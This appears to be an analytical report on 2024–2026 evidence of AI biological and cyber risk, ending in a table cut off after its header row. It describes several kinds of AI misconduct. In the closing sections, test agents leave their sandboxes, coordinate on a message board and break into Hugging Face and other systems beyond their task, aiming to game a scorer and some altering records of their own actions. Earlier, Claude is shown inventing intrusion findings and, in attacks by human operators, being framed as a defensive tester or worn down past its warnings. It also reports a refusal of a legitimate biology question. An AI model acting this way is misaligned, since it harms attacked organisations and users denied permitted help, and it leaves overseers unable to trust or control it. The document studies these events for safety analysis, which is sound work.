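In January 2024 the American think tank RAND published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). As Walsh (2024) describes the study, 15 teams of three each planned one of four biological attacks. All the teams had internet access, and for each attack, two teams also had a chatbot, each a different one. The study found no significant uplift from the chatbots, and its judges considered none of the plans viable.

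RAND concluded that language models did not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group. Walsh thought this might be an overstatement, because the study tested only the ability to plan. The study was also small, with one team per chatbot for each attack, so a single gifted member could change the result. *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism* quotes the researchers' acknowledgment that the results were sensitive to who was on each team.

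The same month, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported a test in which GPT-4 gave biology experts and students "at most a mild uplift" in the accuracy of their answers. The uplift was too small to be conclusive.

Neither study reveals much about later models. In April 2025, researchers from SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit, and other organisations published the virology troubleshooting test on which OpenAI's o3 outperformed most specialists. Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while o3 scored 43.8%, according to TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears*. One Anthropic model improved from 26.9% to 33.6% between its June and October 2024 versions. By May 2026 the latest models scored 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

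### "Cannot rule out" as a decision rule

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models had. According to its *System card* (2025), the company could not rule out that the model gave the level of help these safeguards were meant to contain. According to a press report that Longterm Wiki reproduces, the company described this as help that would substantially increase the ability of people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

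OpenAI did much the same. Fortune (2025) reported that in June OpenAI expected some successors of o3 to reach the "High" level of biological risk in its safety policy. In July it applied that rating to ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI said it was not acceptable to "wait and see" whether an attack occurred before deciding how strong the safeguards should be.

Neither decision rested on proof that the model would enable a novice to make a weapon. Suppose that a test puts the uplift somewhere between L and U, and that T is the highest uplift a developer will accept without extra safeguards. A developer who demands proof of danger adds safeguards only if

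L > T.

One who follows the "cannot rule out" rule adds them unless

U < T.

If the test gives a range of 0.8 to 2.5 and the limit is 2, the two rules give opposite answers. Developers also rely on expert judgement and don't publish a single number like this, but they reason the same way. This reasoning makes sense when unnecessary safeguards do far less harm than a missed danger.

Under this rule, a vague test leads to more caution than a precise one, so a developer that wants fewer restrictions has a reason to test better. Stronger safeguards may only reflect how little the developer knows, so they aren't evidence that a model is dangerous.

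Anthropic's 2026 system cards use two thresholds, CB-1 for known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for new ones. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's policy, says a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. In July Anthropic said it treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. The company had reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5 in June, but said the judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

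That conclusion depends partly on how Anthropic defines the threshold. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that CB-2 used to cover models that could help moderately resourced teams with expert support. Under the 2026 wording, a model must be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that saved a capable team a year of work without replacing its best scientist would not meet the new description, though it might have met the old one.

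### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether high scores on computer-based tests lead to success in the laboratory. Earlier laboratory studies had involved ten people or fewer, or only short tasks. The non-profit Active Site ran this one for eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant methods, and most were undergraduates. They were randomly assigned, 77 to use language models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour lesson in using language models, but no technical guidance, so they had to work out for themselves which methods and materials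 they needed.

The five tasks represented the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence but used only harmless or low-risk materials. Three of them formed the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Four people with models completed the core sequence, against five without. Nearly everyone had expected more successes and a clear advantage for the models.

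| Share completing the core sequence | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The task with the biggest difference was growing cells, where 68.8% of those with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. The difference was not quite statistically significant, though the group with models succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

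Participants with access to models found them less useful by the end of the study than in the second week, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells.

### How no significant effect can go with an estimate of 1.4

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplied success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of at least some benefit at about 86%.

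This is consistent with the main result, because nine successes among 153 people are too few to reliably detect a modest effect. If language models had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, a trial of this size would have detected it only about 36% of the time. The core result alone is compatible with language models multiplying the success rate by anything from 0.25 to 2.62, a range that includes 1.42. The combined estimate uses far more observations, but its interval also includes 1, which would mean no effect.

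The planned comparison is more trustworthy in one respect, because Hong and colleagues chose it before the trial began and turned to the combined estimate only after seeing how few people had finished. Researchers who choose an analysis late can more easily settle, even unintentionally, on one that finds something. Other versions of the statistical model gave broadly similar combined estimates, which is somewhat reassuring.

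For the core sequence, the same statistical model gave a ratio of 1.32. That would raise completions from 66 per 1,000 novices without language models to about 87, with an interval of about 45 to 155. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports some confidence that there was no large effect, and signs of a modest one. On this evidence, a developer whose limit was a tripling of the success rate could rule that out, at least for novices using those models, but one whose limit was a doubling could not.

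The industry had a stake in the outcome, and the Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI companies set up, helped fund the trial and had a seat on the advisory board that authorised publication. But the Forum had no authority over the design, and the analysts fixed their plan for the main analysis before they learned who had used models.

### Is hands-on skill still the main barrier?

The trial seems to support the view that biology is too much of a craft for a chatbot to teach. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that producing a deadly agent is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. Scientists need to work out why a delicate experiment failed, and they can't learn how to do that from a textbook alone. Researchers call such know-how tacit knowledge.

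Others think models are starting to supply this expertise. The SecureBio researchers wrote their virology test to include knowledge that experienced colleagues pass on without writing it down. One of them, Seth Donoughe, told TIME that many past attempts to make a biological weapon failed because the people involved lacked the right expertise. Jasper Götting, also of SecureBio, said in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that there is a stark difference between getting one combined answer and hunting for the pieces yourself.

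The craft explanation does not fully account for the trial's results. Growing cells depends heavily on manual skill and a practised eye, yet more than half of the people without models managed it. Assembling DNA requires correct decisions about sequences and materials, and the models frequently gave wrong answers about these. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and concluded that bad advice had held people back, as well as a lack of tacit knowledge. They also found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice.

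If poor manual skill stopped the novices, better models will help only a little, but if the cause was wrong answers from the models, a repeat of the trial with current ones could turn out quite differently. The summer 2025 results can't show which, because the participants mostly used models such as Claude Opus 4 and o3, and GPT-5 arrived only in the last few weeks. There seems to be no published laboratory trial of 2026 models. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab would be an obvious place to run one. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, it has £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic.

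This trial could not measure how hard it is to get materials, because the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory. Participants also didn't have to combine the separate tasks into one project or hide what they were doing. Governments can regulate materials regardless of what models can do, and in November 2026 Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* noted new US rules on ordering synthetic DNA.

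In April 2026, several biosecurity experts who test chatbots for AI companies made some of their results public. David Relman of Stanford University said that one chatbot described steps in a hypothetical attack that he hadn't thought to ask about, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). The companies replied that such answers reflect public information and do not enable real harm. Relman's account is good evidence that safeguards failed, but without a comparison group it can't show how much the chatbot would have helped an attacker.

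Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, thinks today's chatbots have a relatively limited effect on biological risk, according to enikos.gr's Greek summary of *New York Times* reporting. He thinks this could change as models built specifically for biological research develop. In August 2026, Stanford and the Arc Institute announced that such models had designed complete genomes, 16 of which became working viruses that attack bacteria. These tools are mainly for trained scientists, so a trial with novices is a poor guide to their risks.

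Skill, reliable advice and materials, then, were still serious obstacles for beginners using mid-2025 models. The evidence that they remain as serious for beginners using late-2026 models is much weaker, and there is hardly any public laboratory evidence about trained biologists.

### Requests that look legitimate

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* described five cases in which biologists had used Claude for work that could support weapons development. All of the biologists had got around the company's ban on use from certain countries. Anthropic called them working scientists and did not claim that any of them intended harm.

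In one case, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application to study how a virus might become more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. Such research could lead to a vaccine, but Anthropic was more concerned because it would take place at a military research institute. Another application described experiments to weaken a virus, but the findings could also help someone keep it dangerous or make it more so. Claude Opus 5 drafted all of that application in about an hour, and no filter blocked it.

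Two other researchers worked on toxins, mainly with the stated aim of finding medicines. One asked Claude to keep the descriptions of some substances vague in official progress reports, and may have been concealing a weapons project or protecting unpublished results. The filters let most of this work through because Anthropic had built them to keep beginners away from known weapons of catastrophic potential. In the remaining case, a researcher planned experiments on bird flu much like those that divided scientists in 2011. The filters restricted this person to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that most of the help was clerical.

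Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to state institutions in hostile countries. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company said the cases were not evidence of an imminent threat.

Outsiders can't check these accounts, because Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions, countries and most of the biological agents. Anthropic also benefits commercially if people believe its models are powerful and well guarded. The National (2026) quotes a social media user who complained that the press repeats such claims without asking meaningful questions. The cases remain ambiguous even if every detail is correct.

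Better filters would solve only part of the problem. Suppose one biology request in 10,000 comes from someone planning harm, and a filter catches 99% of those while wrongly stopping 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would stop 99 dangerous ones and 9,999 legitimate ones, so about 99% of the requests it stopped would be legitimate. These figures are invented, and they are optimistic because they assume that the text of a request reveals its purpose.

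Models can also fail to refuse when the purpose is clear. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that in some computer-use tests, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 knowingly gave small amounts of help to efforts to develop chemical weapons, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026).

Anthropic concluded that it can offer its most advanced biological abilities safely only to users it has vetted. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have vetting programmes, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Andrew Weber, a former US defence official, made a similar proposal in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026). Vetting lets a company consider who is asking as well as what they ask. The company still has to use judgement, since the bird flu researcher appeared to work at a credible institution.

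Refusals also hinder some honest researchers. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 5.5 refused a molecular biologist's question about a method for analysing patients' samples. Open-weight models answered it, one of them for five cents, and the biologist rated the best of their answers above the one from Opus 5. A single question isn't enough to rank the models, and the open ones may be less helpful to someone designing a weapon. But where open models can provide the same information, a refusal by Claude does little to stop an attacker who is willing to switch.

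## 2025 to 2026: attacks on computer systems

An AI agent can carry out most of an attack on a computer system by itself, because the attack requires only other computers. Someone planning a biological attack needs materials, a laboratory and practical skill as well as advice.

Computer security is also the clearest case of dual use, because defenders and attackers look for flaws in the same way and differ only in what they do with the flaws they find. A company that hires people to break into its own network wants them to look for flaws as an intruder would.

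The results of attacks are also easy to check. A computer can tell whether an attempt to open a protected file worked, so reinforcement learning can use thousands of practice attempts without a human judge. AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter whose writers reject the idea that rogue agents are inherently catastrophic, conceded in 2026 that it had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at cybersecurity. It now considers attacks by autonomous agents an urgent risk.

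### The measured rise

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures cyber ability with time horizons much like METR's, but at a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. In its self-contained tasks, a model has to find and exploit a weakness. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could handle tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

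In November 2025 AISI estimated that this task length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. If the length doubles every d months, it grows over a year by a factor of

2^(12/d).

That factor is about 2.8 for the first estimate and 5.9 for the second. Starting from 16 minutes, task length would reach 45 minutes after a year at the slower rate and about an hour and a half at the faster one.

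Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI couldn't tell by how much, because its longest task takes an expert 12 hours and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five on every attempt, and the sixth as well once AISI lifted the cap on how much text a model could process, which it uses to keep results comparable. Without the cap, success rates were so high that AISI couldn't calculate a time horizon.

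The earlier acceleration is better established. Leaving out any one model shifts the 4.7-month doubling time only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR's software tasks gave a similar figure of 4.2 months. But AISI had timed experts on little more than a third of its tasks and estimated the rest. It did not know whether the two newest models' results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

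### What a simulated network lacks

A real attack usually requires many steps across several machines. To test whether AI models can carry out such attacks, AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that an attacker must complete 32 steps to take over. AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours to do so.

In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish this test, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. In May a newer version finished in 6 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts each are too few to establish that the newer version was better at this test. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, a gap of three or more successes would appear in about a quarter of comparisons. The newer version's results on "Cooling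 Tower", a simulation involving industrial systems, are stronger evidence of progress. It finished 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had solved the simulation before.

Neither network had anyone defending it. Both lacked much of the security software that companies commonly use, and a model lost nothing by setting off an alarm. Suppose that each of the 32 steps had a 5% chance of alerting a defender, independently of the others. The chance of finishing unnoticed would be

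0.95^32 ≈ 19%.

The 5% figure is invented, and an alert helps only if somebody acts on it in time. Still, an attacker who does well on an unmonitored network may do much worse on a monitored one. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

### Zero Energy

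AISI then spent five months building a harder network called Zero Energy, with help from the security firm SpecterOps and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The network followed many recommended security practices and, unlike The Last Ones, had no planted route for an attacker to find.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the UK's hardest cyber test in all 12 runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse for the test.

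Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, because a model with that rate would succeed in all 12 runs about 5% of the time (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05). The difference between 78% and 100% hardly matters to an attacker who can try again for $168.

It is less clear how far the result applies to real companies. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists many of AISI's reservations. Zero Energy ran automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI system responded to alarms. The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on. Its software also lacked recent security updates. A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no login details. Mathur notes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity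 simulation* that AISI plans to test attacks from outside and inside the network separately.

However, AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A larger budget, better software around the model or a human guide might all improve them. The NCSC said the test did not prove that AI could reliably breach any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC also thought Zero Energy might be more secure than many real company networks. The lack of defenders in the test offers little reassurance to organisations that do not monitor their networks at night.

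### The espionage campaign of 2025

By then attackers had been using AI agents against real targets for more than a year. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. In the ten days after detecting the operation, it banned the accounts and notified affected organisations and the authorities.

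Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as moving from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and giving approval.

The operators exploited the overlap between offensive and defensive work by presenting the operation as defensive testing. Many of the individual tasks would have been legitimate in a real security test. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up. For example, it reported login details that didn't work. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

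The 80% to 90% figure is uncertain because Anthropic inferred it partly from the number and speed of requests, and could see only what the group did with Claude. Any work that people did with other tools would lower the share. The figure also measures the amount of labour without accounting for its importance. Choosing whom to attack, for example, takes little time but matters more than hours of scanning.

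It is also uncertain who was responsible. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attacks, describes the group only as "likely" connected to China, and Anthropic later called the campaign "suspected" state-sponsored. Anthropic's 2025 report did not include a list of technical traces that other security teams could use to check the attribution.

### The breach of Mexican agencies

Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, a single hacker broke into at least nine Mexican public bodies and took 195 million records, according to Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT* (2026). The targets included the federal tax authority and the National Electoral Institute.

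The stolen data totaled 150 gigabytes, or under 800 bytes per record, which is about right for a few lines of text. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so many of them probably appear in more than one record, which makes the number of records a poor guide to the number of victims.

SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies* reports that Claude Code ran about 75% of the commands sent to the government's computers. The hacker also used OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Schneier on Security's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* reports that Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent but eventually complied. Refusals that users can overcome by persisting offer little protection against an attacker who can keep trying for weeks.

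These details come from Gambit Security, an Israeli startup with a commercial interest in drawing attention to such threats. Mexico Business News described the AI use as alleged in its headline, *Hackers Allegedly Used AI Platforms to Breach Mexican Government*. Anthropic investigated the claims and banned the accounts involved, which provides some corroboration but does not confirm Gambit's figures for the data stolen or the share of commands.

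The hacker combined manual work with AI, so the 75% doesn't measure uplift. Gambit's researchers concluded that AI had greatly shortened the intrusions, but nobody can rerun the attack without AI to check.

### From unusual cases to routine use

Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report, which also described the biologists, covered cyber operations from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic found that spies, criminals and lone activists had all adopted the method it first saw in the espionage campaign, helped by free software that reproduces much of it. In these operations, people still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents stole, unlike in the summer 2026 attacks that nobody ordered.

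One group, which Anthropic linked to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. Suspected associates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment, breached a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

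Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable or new, so they don't show how common such attacks are. It also examined a broader sample of 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, though this sample still includes only people it caught. Anthropic found that skill at coordinating AI agents, rather than technical skill, now separated high-risk users from low-risk ones.

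The European Commission detected an attack on 22 October 2026 and temporarily shut down several applications. In November, attackers disrupted Britain's welfare and pensions department and breached a Canadian system for issuing export permits, according to WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026). Officials said that attackers had used AI in all three cases. Canada did not identify the attackers or link its case to the other two.

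In the attack on the Commission, defenders reportedly detected a freely available program that uses a language model to run attacks largely by itself (Help Net Security, *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack*, 2026). Canadian officials said that many of the flaws and methods involved were already well known, but that AI had helped attackers find and use them faster, leaving organisations less time to respond. Neither statement suggests that the attackers needed a model as capable as Mythos Preview or Astra.

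### Who gets the strongest models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but said it was too dangerous for general release. It gave the model to selected partners through Project Glasswing, an effort to repair flaws the model found in important software. The partners included JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre reported in *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* that the model found thousands of serious flaws.

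OpenAI restricted certain functions instead of the whole model. In September it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber attack, the level above "High" in its safety policy, and then began releasing it. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities. Ordinary customers can therefore use the model for other work, but this approach relies on safeguards to recognise dangerous requests. The espionage campaign showed how closely such requests can resemble legitimate ones. AISI later said its Zero Energy results supported the "Critical" rating for both Astra models.

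The case for restriction is that it gives defenders time. How much they gain depends on how quickly they use it. Suppose that they have a lead of L months before attackers get a comparable model, that developers need r months to write a repair, and that half of the remaining users install it every h months. The share still exposed when the lead ends is

0.5^((L − r)/h).

With r = 1 and h = 2, a six-month lead leaves about 18% of users exposed, and a three-month lead leaves half. These numbers are invented, but the formula shows why finding thousands of flaws is not enough to protect users. Someone must repair each flaw, and then every organisation that uses the software must install the repair. Old systems that nobody maintains stay exposed however long the lead lasts.

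The lead may also be short, since comparable abilities could appear in open-weight models in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. A temporary restriction can't replace better defences, but it can still be worthwhile if organisations use the time to build them.

Some people doubted that Mythos Preview was as dangerous as Anthropic claimed. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the US government's AI Action Plan, noted these doubts in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, but pointed out that Anthropic's partners and senior American officials took the threat seriously. He considered the model "right about on trend" for its size and the computing power used to train it.

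AISI found that Mythos Preview exceeded its trends, while Ball judged the model to be on trend. Both can be right, because AISI plotted ability against time and Ball compared the model with others of its size and computing power. A much larger model built sooner than expected can be ahead of AISI's trend and still on Ball's. Being on trend doesn't make a model safe, since the trend itself may lead to dangerous abilities.

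Evidence from actual misuse is ambiguous. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity involving its Mythos-class models up to August 2026. The company's restrictions and safeguards may have worked, or weaker models may have been enough for attackers.

### Does attack or defence gain more?

Anthropic says it keeps releasing models that attackers can use because defenders need the same abilities. Its investigators used Claude to analyse the large amount of data from the espionage campaign. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes how defenders can use AI to strengthen systems in advance, detect and investigate intrusions, and automate the response.

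Defenders have an advantage before an attack because they can search their own software for flaws first and with full access. During an attack, the intruder may have the advantage of speed. Attackers used to lose time and money replacing their tools once security companies learned to recognise them. The Russian-linked group had automated much of that work, and Anthropic warned that capable attackers could now, at least in theory, replace their tools faster than defenders learn to recognise them.

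Much therefore depends on ordinary security work. The NCSC advised organisations to fix flaws within hours instead of days, remove unnecessary internet access and disconnect old systems they can't maintain. It acknowledged that none of this advice was new. A large bank may be able to follow it, but a small town council with one technician probably won't, even if both have access to the same AI model.

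AI as Normal Technology considers it plausible, though not certain, that AI agents will upset the balance between attackers and defenders. But it argues that most cybercriminals use surprisingly little technology, and that their main obstacle is making money from an attack rather than breaking in. A thief with a million stolen records still has to find a buyer or persuade the victim to pay. If that is the main obstacle, a tenfold increase in the number of flaws criminals can exploit won't bring a tenfold increase in their income.

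The ShinyHunters cases partly support this argument. After taking more than a terabyte of data from one company, the criminals published stolen material on a website to press for a ransom, so the theft alone had not brought them the money they wanted. But AI can also help with the business side. One operator used a stolen key to an AI service partly to keep developing an online shop for stolen payment cards. Lower costs can also make attacks profitable even if few victims pay. If an attack costs $10,000 and one victim in 100 pays $500,000, the criminal loses an average of $5,000 per attack. If AI cuts the cost to $1,000, the criminal makes an average profit of $4,000.

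The argument also applies only to people who attack for money. Spies and saboteurs don't need the victim to pay, because a spy succeeds by reading the files and a saboteur by shutting down a hospital or a power station.

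## Summer 2026: agents under test reach real systems

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers, although nobody had told them to. By contrast, spies and criminals who attack with AI agents still choose the targets themselves. Within two months of the break-in, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all disclosed that their agents had entered outside systems during tests.

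### A test with impossible tasks

The OpenAI agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures skill at cyber attack. In each task, an agent must exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", as proof. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company runs such tests to learn what a model can do and which safeguards it needs before release. It had therefore switched off some of the safeguards used in its public products. The agents worked in sandboxes, virtual computers that should have kept them off the internet and apart from one another.

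The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that ExploitGym's makers think 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the required way. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both safety organisations. The three spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records.

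### Two months of warning signs

The trouble began in ordinary training, on tasks that had nothing to do with hacking, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August. On 8 May an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet from linked files, which it couldn't open because it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent kept looking for a way to get the files and tried, unsuccessfully, to break into one of the few services it could reach. On 12 May another agent, which needed a missing protein file, left a note asking other agents for it. More notes followed and grew into a message board.

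By 26 May some agents had reached the internet, and at about that time an internal team noticed this and the messages. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test, but those on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed a shared internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, closed the weaknesses it had found and restarted the cyber tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for this response did not know that the message board existed.

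### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. One of them, whose task was impossible, created a message board and asked for help. Wijk and colleagues found that by 13 July roughly 1,200 agents had used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

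Agents seem to have turned to the board because some tasks were impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other.

The agents organised themselves into large projects. One coordinator handed out about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. Others recruited agents with little working budget left, for experiments likely to make those agents fail their own tasks. The agents sometimes came into conflict, and OpenAI quotes one agent's complaint that others had ignored its requests to pause.

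On 11 July hundreds of agents turned to attacking Hugging Face. About 700 eventually took part, or 58% of the 1,200 that used the board. That percentage understates how readily they joined, because not all 1,200 were running at the time. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined. At least one agent refused because it judged the plan malicious.

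### What seemed to motivate the agents

Hugging Face thought the agents were looking for answers to the test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write its account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI also named the search for answers as a main cause.

Wijk and colleagues found instead that the agents searched Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the automatic scorer. Many agents could already produce the correct flag by a shortcut, but they inferred from the published description of ExploitGym that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. They looked for records of other test runs, which might show how the scorer worked.

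OpenAI's version of the test did not include such a check. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had, so the attack gained them nothing.

On both accounts, the agents were trying to get a good score, not to damage Hugging Face. The second account is better supported, because Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' messages and reasoning, while Hugging Face had to work from what the agents did on its own machines. It is also more worrying, because an agent trying to deceive an examiner has a reason to falsify records, whereas one looking for an answer can stop when it finds one. At least 20% of the agents expressed clear interest in altering the record of their own actions, and about 7% did so in small trials. In every case the three investigators saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer and not people, but people rely on the same records to oversee agents.

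Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. One called it "arguably unauthorized" and possibly risky, but added that it would serve the goal. The agents that joined tended to reason that the board's research would be useful to many of them, and they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

These findings rely on analysis by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack, because most of the roughly 1,300 records were too long for people to read. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had misled them.

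### Who noticed and what harm was done

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It contained the attack, reported it to the police and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm only on 19 July, six days after the last serious activity at Hugging Face. OpenAI made the connection to the attack the next day and announced it on 21 July.

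The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained login details and some internal data. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face said they had accessed only five customer datasets, all apparently related to the tests. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also copied private test data into a public dataset. *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had entered four other public services, and Reuters named a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs as another victim.

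From 13 to 19 July the agents turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained full administrator access to a cluster of research computers. OpenAI said none of this affected customer data or its products.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, counted the episode among "significant loss of control events", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. It doesn't meet the definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, which requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. Here, Hugging Face cut the agents off within days, and OpenAI began containing them soon after its alarm. On the scale that Stix and colleagues proposed, the breach was a deviation, since the known damage was far below $1.4 billion. But OpenAI regained control only because it noticed the agents, which had by then spent about a week working their way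 into its own research computers.

### Incidents at other developers

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched more than 141,000 test runs for signs that its models had reached the internet, PBS reported. It found three breaches of outside organisations. The company later disclosed a fourth, according to Tondapu's *Is AI slipping beyond human control?*

Failures this rare are easy to miss. If Anthropic had examined a random 10,000 of the 141,000 runs, the chance of finding none of the three breaches would have been

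(1 − 10,000/141,000)^3 ≈ 80%.

The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists the main disclosures up to late October. AndreyEx's Russian-language article *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* covers another case, at the research company Trajectory Labs.

| Developer | Date (2026) | Stage | What the agents reached | Known harm | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
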